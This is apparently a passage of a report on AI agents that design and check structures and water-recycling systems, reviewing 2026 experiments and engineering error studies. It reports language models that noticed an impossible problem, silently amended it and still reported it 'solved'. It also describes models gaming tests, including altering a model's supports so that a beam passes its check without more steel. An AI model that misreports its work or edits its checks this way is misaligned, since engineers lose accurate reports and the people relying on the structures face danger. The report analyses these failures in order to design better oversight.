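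An agent that revises one faulty design until it passes can do the same. If every revision is still faulty but has an independent 5% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one will pass within 60 attempts is about 95%. This is the rule of three again, applied to the check's failures. An agent that can see why each version failed may need far fewer attempts.

A held-out check, one that the designer never saw or optimised against, can undo much of the damage. The table assumes that both checks accept every adequate design. In the third column, the held-out check wrongly passes 5% of the faulty designs that passed the first check. In the last column, it wrongly passes 60% of them because it shares the first check's weaknesses.

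| Adequate candidates | Faulty after one check | Faulty after an independent held-out check | Faulty after a held-out check with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 17% | 1% | 11% |
| 1% | 83% | 20% | 75% |

Keeping a test secret is therefore not enough if the test shares the agent's blind spots, and only experiments can show how much language models' blind spots overlap. A held-out check also stops being held out once the agent learns the result and tries again, because the result then guides its search.

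Certificates are more reliable when an agent tries many candidates, because a correct checker never passes a design that lacks the certified property. But the search will then tend to find designs with weaknesses the certificate does not cover, such as slender members that buckle.

### One fault in a thousand places

Suppose a thousand settlements each hire a different designer, and each roof has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious fault. On average one roof is faulty, and the chance of ten or more faulty roofs is roughly one in ten million. Now suppose all thousand settlements use the same AI agent, which has a 0.1% chance of misunderstanding how snow drifts against a raised edge and so making the same serious mistake in every roof. The average is still one faulty roof, but the chance that all thousand are faulty is now one in a thousand.

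This can happen because copies of a model have the same training, and so much the same gaps in knowledge. Random variation between runs may change the layout of a roof without correcting the mistake about snow. If copies of that model also check the designs, they may miss the mistake a thousand times. Human engineers also repeat faults, because they share textbooks, software and standard details, and investigators have found the same faulty connection in many buildings. But a thousand engineers are more likely to include someone who learned about snowdrifts elsewhere and questions the design.

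Failures also do more harm when they happen at the same time. If one settlement loses its roof, its people can move to the next settlement. If a hard winter brings down many roofs at once, people may have nowhere to go, and there may be too few crews and too little steel for repairs.

Even sound designs need stricter failure-rate targets when people copy them widely. Littlewood and Strigini note that a failure rate of one in a billion per hour means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each of 1,000 roofs has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will collapse within 50 years.

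The one real advantage of copying is that owners can learn from each other's failures. If they record which version of the agent designed each roof, they can warn the other 999 settlements after the first collapse, and engineers can work out one repair for all of them. This helps only settlements whose roofs did not fall in the same storm.

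## Experiments with AI systems as designers

A check has to catch more when the designer makes mistakes more often or fails to report the problems it runs into. Experiments published in 2026 measured both error rates and reporting, but mostly for small structures whose correct answers the researchers already knew.

### Writing and running a structural model

In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on flat frames of up to five storeys. (A hallucination is a plausible error that a language model makes up.) Separate agents handle the nodes, members, loads and script, much as in the same group's work with SAP2000. The script here runs in OpenSees, an open-source analysis program. Between steps, ordinary code checks for duplicate nodes, members with a missing end and unconnected nodes. If it finds any,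 the agents have to try again.

The system was right 99% of the time over ten runs on each of 20 frames. An earlier version, in which one agent worked out all the geometry, averaged 91% and dropped to 60% on one frame. Older general-purpose models did far worse when they had to write the whole script at once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 37% and GPT-4o never succeeding.

Trial versions that ran every agent on the same language model were right between 69% and 90% of the time, and their errors are the most useful. One frame had storeys 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres high, so its top three floors should have been at 12, 14 and 15 metres, but an agent put them at 13, 16 and 18. In another frame, an agent left the load off one beam. In a third, an agent entered the same member twice and the script failed to run. The third error is the least dangerous because a failed script gets somebody's attention,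 whereas a solver will still analyse a frame with the wrong floor heights.

Small error rates add up in a long script. A complete SAP2000 script for a three-dimensional frame can exceed a thousand lines. If each line had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of thousand-line scripts would be correct. Getting 90% of them right, the accuracy Geng and colleagues reported for their three-dimensional frames, would require an error rate of about one in 9,500 lines.

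They reached 90% by giving each agent a small part of the job. When they merged the two agents that write the script into one, the system never correctly modelled any of the three frames they tried. They also asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the whole script directly, and neither got any of the ten frames right. The general-purpose models were at a disadvantage, because SAP2000 accepts only exact table names and they were given only the description of the frame, while the specialised agents had a template of the syntax in their instructions. SAP2000 could import just 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts and 47% of Gemini's. But some errors were unrelated to syntax. GPT-5.4 turned an opening three bays wide into one that ran the full width of the building, and Gemini left out many of the beams.

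Even the successful system sometimes gave columns the properties of beams, left out loads or added loads that nobody had specified. Its automatic checks covered the geometry but not these parts of the model, so the errors got through. An engineer could catch many of the load errors by adding up the vertical forces at the supports and comparing the total with the load in the brief, but this would not reveal swapped beam and column properties.

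### Designing with a checker in the loop

In those experiments, the description already gave the size of every member. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents choose the sizes. Their 44 test cases were beams, trusses and small frames. The language model DeepSeek V4 proposed a design, OpenSees computed the forces and movements, and a fixed program compared the results with limits from design codes, such as the maximum permitted sag.

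On the first attempt, 25 of the 44 designs (56.8%) met the limits, and every truss and frame failed. Dividing the work among more agents made no difference, but feedback from the fixed program helped. The program reported what had failed, by how much, and in which direction to change it, for example that the sag was 21% over the limit and the beam should be deeper. With up to ten rounds of this feedback to the language model, 98.6% of runs ended in a design that met the limits. The runs that still failed, about six out of 440, were all frames with layouts so poor that no change in member sizes could make up for them. The system marked these as failures and left them to the engineer.

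This is good evidence that a language model can use a solver's feedback to repair a simple design, but weaker evidence that the designs are sound, because the same program guided the repairs and judged the results. If the program lacked a rule, a design could break that rule without being corrected or marked down. Luo and colleagues did test the solver separately on ten standard cases, where it agreed with textbook formulas or with ANSYS, another analysis program, to within 3%. That supports the computed forces but does not show whether the list of rules is complete.

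The repaired designs also had smaller safety margins. Their lowest safety factors averaged 6.7, down from 10.4, and they used about 5.8% less material. Designers are supposed to cut waste, and 6.7 is still generous, but spare strength also protects people against problems that nobody thought to check. An agent that improves its score by removing material will remove that protection first.

Luo and colleagues' description of the initial beam sizes conflicts with their results. They list eight simply supported beams as undersized, yet all eight passed on the first attempt, and they list all nine continuous beams as adequate, yet four failed. This makes their account of what each part of the feedback contributed less reliable than the overall rise from 56.8% to 98.6%.

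### Revising a set of drawings

Contractors build from drawings, and a late change to one dimension can alter dozens of numbers across several sheets. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested seven AI models on the construction drawings of real bridges and tunnels. The best models read the drawings very well. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 93% of the questions about single sheets and about 95% of those that required several.

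The models did much worse at changing a drawing. In each of 19 design tasks, the model received one page as an editable file, images of the other pages in the set, and a new dimension. In one task, a concrete slab widens from 325 to 350 centimetres. If its reinforcing bars are 25 centimetres apart, the wider slab needs 15 bars instead of 14, ignoring the concrete cover at the edges. The total length and weight of the steel then change, and the model has to put each new figure in the right place on the page.

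GPT-6 Astra correctly updated 48% of the values that needed to change, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a related OpenAI model, correctly updated 49%. Astra left another 18% at their old values and got the remaining 34% wrong or left them out. Because the values depend on each other, one early mistake can make many others wrong. In a task about the cap of a bridge support, Astra gave one bar a length of 7,902 millimetres instead of 8,712 and left another bar unchanged, which made every total wrong.

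Zheng and colleagues also gave each finished page an overall score out of 100 for its lines, layers, text and dimensions. Layers are the named groups, such as outlines or reinforcement, into which designers sort a drawing file's contents. They then scored an unaltered copy of the page the model had started from.

| Page submitted | Average score | Changed values written correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copy of the old page | 64.1 | none |
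| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.1 | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.1 | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.2 | 49% |

The copy of the old drawing scored higher than the two GPT-6 models because they lost more points through wrong changes than they gained through right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the copy's score because it changed less. The copy's higher score doesn't make it the better design, since nobody could build the new slab from it.

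The scoring program compares each page with the designers' own file and does not check whether the structure would stand, so the scores do not measure danger. Layers count for 40% of the total, although a line on the wrong layer prints exactly like one on the right layer. With only 19 tasks, the difference between 48% and 49% is not meaningful. But a model that gets half of the changed values right in a reinforcement drawing needs someone to check all of them.

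The models took only 1.2 to 2.5 times as many steps to redraw a whole set of 5 to 14 pages as to redraw one page, so they spent far fewer steps on each page. The GPT-6 models scored 3 to 5 points lower per page than when they redrew the same pages one at a time, and the loss grew with the size of the set. Sets for real projects can contain hundreds of sheets. Zheng and colleagues also gave three models a script that flagged general faults in a redrawn page, such as a dimension that didn't match the length of its line. On the eight pages they tested, the script raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 7.5 points but hardly changed the scores of the GPT-6 models. Most of the better models' remaining mistakes broke none of the general rules, so a checker would need information about what the drawing should contain to find them.

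### Problems that have no solution

The task in all of these experiments had a right answer, but real briefs sometimes contradict themselves. A good engineer who notices a contradiction stops and asks about it. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether language models also stop when a brief contradicts itself.

The researchers wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other differed in a single figure or assumption that made it impossible. In one pair, a beam 7.8 metres long rests on a bed that, like soil, can push it up but cannot pull it down. The beam carries two heavy loads, the larger one well to the right, and its left end lifts by 3.49 millimetres. In the valid version, a gauge at the left end shows this rise, while in the impossible version it shows the end moving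 down by 2.84 millimetres. In other impossible problems, a beam carries more than its collapse load or a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed.

Yang and Wang solved every problem by two independent methods, which had to agree to one part in a million. For three of the five types of problem, they also confirmed each planted flaw with OpenSees. They then gave the problems to 14 models in late September and early October 2026, without tools or any warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A model counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld the answer.

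GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Some older or smaller models rejected almost none, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, which rejected two, and Sonnet 5, which rejected three. In the problem about the beam with the gauge, Sonnet 5 took the gauge's false reading as proof that the end of the beam had stayed down.

Models that solved more valid problems were not necessarily better at rejecting impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19. But GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected only 7.

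Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, gave a total of 90 replies to impossible problems, and in 12 of these they did not reject the problem. The model pointed out the flaw in all 12, but in 11 it then changed the problem to one that made sense, answered that, and reported the original as "solved". For instance, Fable 5.1 wrote that a gauge reading was inconsistent with a beam, ignored the reading, and gave the correct answer for a beam whose end lifts.

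### A status that hides the correction

An engineer who reads Fable 5.1's reply learns about the inconsistency and may even find the corrected answer helpful. In an automated design process, however, a program usually takes only the status and the numbers from a fixed place in the output and passes them to the next program. Here it would pass on "solved" and a set of plausible figures. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, so even a program that read the whole structured part would have missed it.

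The settlement's recycling loop shows why this could matter. Suppose that, according to the brief, the loop recovers 98% of its water, each use adds 10 milligrams of a contaminant per litre, treatment removes none of it, and the used water settles at 300 milligrams per litre. These figures cannot all be right, because with no removal the level would reach 500. An agent could change the level to 500, or it could keep the 300 and assume that treatment removes about 1.4% of the contaminant on each pass. Either change makes the problem solvable, but only a measurement can show which is true. If the agent picks one and just reports the problem as solved, it has made a decision that belonged to the engineers, and they may never find out.

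The same is true of the gauge. If a real gauge disagrees with a calculation, the gauge may be broken or the model of the beam may be wrong. Engineers validate models with such measurements, so an agent that quietly discards them removes evidence that its own assumptions are wrong.

The 11 replies are limited evidence. Eight involve the beam and its gauge, where ignoring the reading is a natural way to repair the problem. AI raters, not engineers, classified the replies, although numerical checks confirmed which problem each answer fitted. The models also had only two labels to choose from, and neither describes a correct answer to an amended question.

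Other results in the same study are more worrying. On 20 simpler pairs, the same three models failed to reject 23 of the 60 impossible problems. Only 11 of those replies mentioned the flaw, and the other 12 contained no warning.

The results also changed from one run to another. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs. About a day later, with the same prompts and under the same model name, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much. In either case, a single test of an agent is not enough to rely on.

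### What a different answer format changed

Yang and Wang also retested four Anthropic models with a different set of labels, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed". Models that chose "flawed" were then asked for the type of defect and a reason. The instructions still did not tell them to check the problem. The table compares the two formats over the same period. Sonnet 5's figures cover 16 pairs because it reached a usage limit.

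| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" | Valid problems solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

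Asking for a type of defect probably prompted Opus 4.8 to look for one, rather than just giving it a better word for a flaw it had already noticed. In most of its earlier failures it had not mentioned the flaw at all, but with the new format it rejected every impossible problem.

But three of the four models solved fewer valid problems, and two of them wrongly rejected two valid problems each. Sonnet 5.5 did not benefit overall from the change. It handled both problems correctly in 26 pairs under the old format and 25 under the new one.

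The new format seems worthwhile for the settlement if it only replaces missed contradictions with false alarms, because a false alarm takes up an hour of an engineer's time, while a missed contradiction could kill people. But a wrong answer to a valid problem could be just as dangerous as a missed flaw. Yang and Wang sensibly recommend testing both valid and flawed problems again whenever the model or the answer format changes. They also suggest adding a separate verifier that can refuse an answer, which would work regardless of how the answer form is worded.

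The models worked without tools. An agent with a solver might do better, but it might also do worse, because a solver will return numbers for almost any consistent set of inputs, including inputs the agent has just altered.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A model that corrects a problem and reports the correction at least leaves a record. Findings from 2026 indicate that models also sometimes game their tests, getting a good score without doing the intended task. A coding agent can do this by editing the test, or by writing a program that gives the right output only for the test's inputs. The danger to people who depend on the result is the same whether or not the model had anything like an intention to cheat.

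Design agents have similar opportunities. A 10-metre beam carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre has to resist a bending moment of 250 kilonewton-metres if its ends are free to turn. Suppose the agent has chosen a beam that can resist only 200. It could choose a larger beam, or it could change the supports in the computer model so that they hold the ends rigid, which reduces the greatest moment to 167. The design then passes the check without more steel. If the real supports let the ends turn, the moment will be 25% greater than the beam can resist.

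The solver cannot detect the change, because the altered model is a valid model of a different beam. Engineers can prevent this trick by storing the loads, supports and materials in a file the agent can read but not edit, and by running the final check from that file on a computer the agent cannot reach. Luo and colleagues do part of this by keeping the span and load fixed while the agent refines a design.

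Locking the inputs helps only if people wrote them. If the agent decides which loads to consider, it can make a roof pass by leaving out drifting snow, and locking the file preserves the omission. Someone else then has to draw up a second list of loads without seeing the agent's, and test the finished roof against it.

A badly chosen score can reward the wrong behaviour even if no model games it. GPT-5.6 Sol earned a higher page score than the newer models because it changed less of the drawing. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of Yang and Wang's impossible problems, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8, but it also rejected 14 of the valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Yang and Wang could see this only because they had paired each impossible problem with a valid one. A client who tests design agents should likewise include both sound and faulty designs,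 and count how many of each the agent gets right.

### Drains, treatment plants and recycling

All the experiments described so far concern structures or mechanical parts. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with drainage, but its agents operate a system that engineers have already designed. One agent reads official weather warnings. Another uses those warnings, sensor readings and written advice from experienced operators to decide when to run seven pumps in two pumping stations. A final step checks each decision against set rules and returns to the ordinary pump controls if the decision breaks them.

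Tian and colleagues tested the agents on a computer model of a sewer network in an eastern Chinese city, using ten real rainstorms. Under the ordinary controls, which start a pump when the water in its tank reaches a set level, about 1,166,000 cubic metres flooded or overflowed across the ten storms. The agents cut the total by 77%, to about 264,000. A conventional optimising program cut it to about 172,000, but it had complete data on the water throughout the network and as much computing time as it needed, which no real operator has.

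The agents did well mainly because they started pumping before the rain arrived. A simple rule that turned on the pumps whenever the weather service issued a warning might have achieved much of the same benefit. Tian and colleagues did not test one, so it is hard to say how much the language models contributed. All ten storms came with a warning, so the results don't show how the agents would perform in a storm that nobody forecast.

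Mistakes in operating a drain are also much easier to correct than mistakes in designing one. If an agent starts a pump at the wrong time, an operator can correct it within minutes, and the old controls remain available, but a pipe that the agent made too narrow stays in the ground for decades and causes trouble in every severe storm. Designers who count on an agent to run the pumps well might choose a smaller pipe, and the homes above it would then depend on the agent, the pumps and the weather warnings all working during a storm.

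*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) tests engineering knowledge more broadly, with 57,750 questions and answers in nine fields. By its scheme, these include 150 design questions on water treatment and 150 on hydrology, the study of how water moves over and through the ground. The best models tested, which date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged more than 4.3 out of 5 across the whole set. An average over nine fields can hide poor results in one subject, a problem Naser and colleagues warn about in other tests. The benchmark also grades only written answers, so a high score doesn't show that a model can design a treatment plant that works.

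No AI system in these experiments was asked to size a sewer network, design a treatment plant or close the water loop of a sealed habitat. The settlement therefore cannot use the experiments' success rates to estimate how likely an agent is to design its drains or recycling loop correctly.

The structural results may not carry over either. Luo and colleagues' agents improved because a solver and a list of code limits showed exactly how far each beam was from passing. A hydraulic model could provide similar feedback for the drains if somebody chose which storms to simulate. For the recycling loop, the quality of the feedback would depend on how accurately the removal rates were measured and how complete the list of contaminants was.

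## Experiments with human and machine checkers

In most of those experiments, researchers could check the AI systems' work because they already had the right answers. Nobody has the right answer for a new roof or recycling loop, so an engineer, a program or another AI system has to find mistakes without an answer to compare against.

### Engineers looking for errors

The most direct way to test a check is to plant errors in a calculation and see which ones the checkers find. In a survey reported in *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV*, Stewart and Melchers gave engineers wind-load calculations for a low frame, with several errors planted in them. They examined how the engineers' success in finding errors varied with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent looking. The mathematical models of checking then in use were too simple to fit the results. In *Checking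 Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) proposed replacements that allow for the size of the error, the time and the checker's experience. They used surveys of practising engineers to study detailed checks by an independent engineer and quicker overview checks, and undergraduates' reassessments of exam answers to study self-checking. The survey data behind the new models were limited.

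A firm therefore can't assume that a check finds a fixed share of errors, though simulations often make that assumption for convenience. *Error Control in Member Design* simulates an engineer sizing a sloping roof beam in a steel frame, followed by various checks. Two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error, and efficiencies between 0.6 and 0.9 were the most beneficial. If efficiency means the share of errors that a check finds, two checks at 0.6 leave 16% of the errors and two at 0.9 leave 1%. Both figures hold only if the second checker isn't prone to miss the same errors as the first.

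*Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) looks at which errors are likely to survive. It divides the design of a concrete beam into small steps and gives each an error rate, taken mostly from surveys. People got a one-step calculation wrong 1.28% of the time, misread a table 1.26% of the time and misread a chart 2% of the time. A six-step calculation went wrong about six times as often as a one-step one. At these rates, about a quarter of designs would contain at least one mistake.

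The simulated designer also applied a common-sense check, repeating the work if a result looked unreasonable, for instance because the beam was more than 50% deeper or shallower than it should have been. The table gives the average number of errors per 1,000 designs.

| Step | Errors before self-correction | Errors after self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 205 | 27 |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 |
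| Reading values from tables | 50 | 35 |
| Choosing steel bars from a table | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 285 | 76 |

Self-correction removed almost nine in ten calculation errors but fewer than a third of the errors in reading tables. A misplaced decimal point can make a beam five metres deep, which anyone would question, but reading the wrong row of a table usually gives a believable size. The exact figures depend on where Stewart set the limits of "unreasonable", and a real designer doesn't know the correct depth. Still, the pattern suggests that an AI agent's design would be hard to check, because an agent that uses a solver makes few arithmetic mistakes and its remaining mistakes are more likely to resemble the misread table. In the settlement, for example, a removal rate of 50% looks as reasonable as one of 10%.

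Interviews show how engineers find mistakes in real projects. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) reports on 87 problems that engineers described, 14 of which came to light only in the field. In 39 cases, one engineer had found a mistake in another's work. The article takes this as proof of the value of review by a second person, but also notes that most of the engineers interviewed were experienced and spend more of their time reviewing others' work, and that people may prefer not to talk about their own mistakes. Hanson (2021), in *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, collected 145 pieces of information from 35 structural engineers to help train others to catch their own errors early. Interviews like these can't supply a catch rate, because nobody can describe an error that nobody has found. Checks may therefore miss more than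 the 16% of problems that came to light only in the field in the 2014 article.

Checkers also have to decide what counts as an error, which is hard when competent engineers disagree. Fröderberg and Thelandersson gave practising engineers the same building to work on and found considerable differences in their results. Building codes may add to the disagreement, since many engineers worry that the codes have become harder to use as they have grown. *Wind Loading* (2010) describes a way to test this, called a Trial Design Problem, in which many practising engineers use the code to solve the same problem and the organisers compare their solutions. A client could also give the problem to several AI agents. If the engineers' answers vary by 20%, a checker has little reason to reject an agent's design for differing from one of them by 10%.

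### Trusting the computer's output

In *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, Savoie and Frey (2012) tested whether engineers using a simulation notice a mistake in it when, as is usual, they are not looking for one. Their subjects were 54 engineers at Draper Laboratory, an American engineering company, with a median of 12 years' experience.

The engineers had to adjust a small catapult so its ball landed 2.44 metres away. They could choose between two values for each of seven settings, such as the launch angle, the number of rubber bands and whether the arm was aluminium or magnesium. A simulation gave the landing distance for each combination. Savoie and Frey had swapped the masses of the two arms in the simulation, so the heavier arm behaved like the lighter one. They told the engineers only to treat the simulation as though a colleague had sent it and they were running it for the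 first time.

Half of the engineers changed one setting at a time and kept each change that helped. The others followed a standard statistical plan of eight runs, which estimates the effect of every setting efficiently but changes four of the seven settings between any two runs. Afterwards, Savoie and Frey asked everyone whether the results had seemed reasonable and, if not, which setting was to blame. Fourteen of the 27 engineers who had changed one setting at a time identified the arm, compared with 1 of the 27 who had followed the statistical plan. If the two methods were equally good for spotting the mistake, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 experiments.

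Videos of the engineers hearing each result suggest a reason. Two analysts judged whether the engineers looked surprised. Those who changed one setting at a time looked surprised 22 times out of 26 when the swapped masses affected the comparison they were making, and 52 times out of 131 when they didn't. Those using the statistical plan looked surprised about as often in both cases. An engineer can easily predict what a heavier arm will do, but when the arm, the ball, the angle and the temperature all change at once, the engineer has to estimate four effects and add them up, so almost any result seems possible.

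Knowledge of physics also helped, but an engineer would have needed a score more than two standard deviations above average to make up for using the statistical plan. Savoie and Frey also suggest that the plan may have made the results seem more authoritative, or that the engineers may have forgotten their expectations by the time the effects were calculated. The experiment covers only one simulation, one mistake and one company. It may also make engineers look more alert than they usually are, because Savoie and Frey tried to prevent complacency by asking them to predict every result before hearing it. Even with this precaution, nearly half of those using the better method missed a mistake in first-year physics.

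An AI agent that produces 200 versions of a roof overnight puts its reviewer in the worse position, because the versions may differ in dozens of ways. The remedy that Savoie and Frey recommend takes little effort. The engineer starts from a case they understand well and simplifies the changes until they can predict the result. For the settlement's recycling loop, an engineer could ask the agent to raise the removal rate from zero to 10% and change nothing else. At 98% recovery, the final level in the used water should fall from 50 times the amount added on each pass to about 8.5 times. If it falls only to 40 times, something is wrong with the model.

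Luo and colleagues ask for this kind of attention earlier, before the solver runs. Their system draws the structure, shows the user its dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for confirmation. This is meant to catch misreadings such as taking a beam's total length for its span. The check is worth doing, but a user who has confirmed a hundred correct drawings may not look closely at the next one.

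A 2023 experiment also provides direct evidence that people rely too much on language models, though its subjects were management consultants, not engineers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues included a business problem chosen so that GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who had GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without it. Newer models would make fewer such mistakes, but people could then get less practice in noticing them.

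### A solver as the only judge

A program might notice mistakes more reliably than people do. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether a solver or a language model decides that a building design is good enough. The title plays on "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and accept whatever the AI writes as long as it runs.

The VB-Bench benchmark contains 3,577 buildings, some invented and others based on real buildings or published descriptions. The design limits come from the building codes of China, Europe, the United States, Japan, India and New Zealand. The main experiments used only 260 of the buildings, and the headline scores come from 130 of those. In these 130, the designer has to add a concrete wall or a core (the stiff shaft that usually surrounds the lifts and stairs) because thicker columns alone are not enough.

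The researchers' own system, PE-Loop, divides the work between a language model and ordinary software. The language model reads the brief and chooses a starting layout. A program then tests the layout with the thickest permitted columns, up to 2.5 metres square. If the building passes, the program searches for the thinnest columns that still pass. It does this by repeatedly halving the range of sizes, which takes at most six tests for 45 sizes. If even the thickest columns fail, the language model is given the limits the building broke and chooses one change, such as adding another wall. After three such changes or 15 solver runs, the system stops and reports that it found no acceptable design.

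The search assumes that thicker columns never make the worst result worse. Where that is false, PE-Loop may miss the thinnest acceptable column. But the language model can't approve anything itself, and a final solver run still confirms that the chosen design passes.

Jiang and colleagues compared PE-Loop with four general-purpose agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and ran each with the same four language models. The other agents could use the solver just as often but decided themselves when to stop and what to submit. Depending on the language model, PE-Loop's designs met the limits in 77% to 91% of cases, and Codex's did so in 14% to 83%.

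Jiang and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on who gives the verdict and not on the strength of the language model. The comparison between agents is weak evidence for this, because the agents differed in other ways. For example, with the Kimi K3 model, an agent called Openclaw ran out of time on 93% of its attempts, so its 5% pass rate is little evidence about its judgement. With another model, GLM 5.2 Fast, Claude Code met the limits 87% of the time, compared with 77% for PE-Loop.

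### Replacing the solver with a language model

Jiang and colleagues also ran a better test, in which only the judge changed. They ran PE-Loop three times on each of 60 harder buildings, for a total of 180 attempts, then repeated the experiment with a language-model judge in place of the solver. The judge received the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, but none of the solver's results. At the end, the solver checked every submitted design. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

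| Judge during design | Designs accepted | Accepted and compliant | Accepted but noncompliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| The language model that also chose the repairs (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 89 | 37 | 52 |
| A stronger language model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 72 | 31 | 41 |

With the first language-model judge, 58.43% of the accepted designs broke at least one limit. The stronger judge accepted fewer designs but was hardly more trustworthy, since 56.94% of those broke a limit too. Using a language-model judge also reduced the number of compliant designs from 140 to 37 or 31, depending on the judge, because PE-Loop relies on the judge to decide what needs repair. When the judge wrongly reported a fault or missed one, the system wasted effort on the wrong change. Runs with a language-model judge also took two to three times as long.

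The solver's result of zero was guaranteed, because the same solver evaluated the designs during the search and scored them afterwards.

The language models also had a nearly impossible task. Calculating how far a 30-storey building sways requires solving thousands of equations, and an experienced engineer couldn't do it from a list of dimensions either. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a language model should not replace a solver on questions a solver can answer. It doesn't show how well a language model would judge a design if it also had the solver's results, or whether it could spot a missing load, which a solver can't do. The 58% comes from only 60 of the benchmark's thousands of buildings, with one designer model.

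### Passing a check the agent never saw

A solver's approval covers only the things it checks. During the design, PE-Loop's solver mostly checked stiffness, such as how far each storey moves sideways relative to the one below and how much the building twists. Jiang and colleagues then tested the designs with held-out checks, which were not used in the search: a simulation of a recorded earthquake, a simulation of gusting wind, and a rule about the proportions of beams. The table gives PE-Loop's results as a share of 390 attempts for each language model.

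| Language model | Passed the optimised check | Also passed earthquake check | Also passed wind check | Also passed beam rule | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91% | 61% | 70% | 46% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 62% | 71% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77% | 58% | 69% | 35% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 77% | 59% | 67% | 40% | 27% |

Between 61% and 70% of the designs the solver accepted failed at least one held-out check. That is no better than the share of noncompliant designs that the language-model judges accepted, although the two figures come from different sets of buildings and different tests. The solver rejects any design that breaks a rule on its list, however persuasive the argument for the design, but it can't enforce rules missing from the list.

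The beam rule caused the most failures. Two Chinese codes require the clear span of a beam, measured between the faces of its columns, to be at least four times its depth. In PE-Loop's designs, the beams normally get deeper as the columns get thicker. If the columns are 1.4 metres wide and their centres are 6 metres apart, the beam is 1.12 metres deep and spans 4.6 metres, or 4.1 times its depth, so it passes. If the columns grow to 1.45 metres, the beam is 1.16 metres deep and spans 4.55 metres, or 3.9 times its depth, so it fails. PE-Loop tried thicker columns before it tried another wall, so it often broke the rule. The other agents broke it less often, but still in 43% to 51% of their otherwise acceptable designs on a separate set of 59 buildings.

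When Jiang and colleagues built the beam rule into the search, every design that passed the optimised check also obeyed the rule. The share passing the optimised check fell from 91% to 62%, because some designs had passed only by breaking the rule. But the share passing every check rose from 36% to 45%, and the average building needed about 10% less concrete. Building a failed held-out check into the search is the best use of it, though the beam rule is then no longer held out.

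On the same 59 buildings, a program that optimised harder against the solver, without any language model, found acceptable designs as often as PE-Loop, in 98% of cases. But only 19% to 31% of its designs passed the wind check, against 72% of PE-Loop's. PE-Loop's designs used 5.7% more concrete, and that spare material may explain part of the difference. The language model may also have chosen better layouts, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

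A building that passed every check might still be unsafe. The earthquake check used a single record, applied in one horizontal direction. Both the earthquake and wind checks assumed that the building springs back without damage, and both used the same computer model of the building as the original check, so an error in that model's supports would affect all of the checks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to validate the designs with an independent solver.

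Other gaps concern strength. The test software doesn't provide the forces in individual members, so the researchers could not apply the code's limit on compression in columns. They also analysed gravity, wind and earthquakes separately and took the worst result. This isn't conservative for the force in a column, which carries the building's weight while the ground shakes, although the researchers describe it that way. For most of the buildings, they worked out the floor plan from the floor area by assuming a fixed ratio of length to width.

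These gaps do not undermine the comparison between judges, and the researchers state that their certificate covers only the listed rules, not a building's safety. But a roof that passed this kind of test would still need checks of strength and buckling, and at least one check based on a separately built model, before the settlement could build it.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

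If one language model is a poor judge, a client might ask several and take the majority answer. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and the coding agents that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same cases. Two studies from 2025 suggest that such shared errors are widespread.

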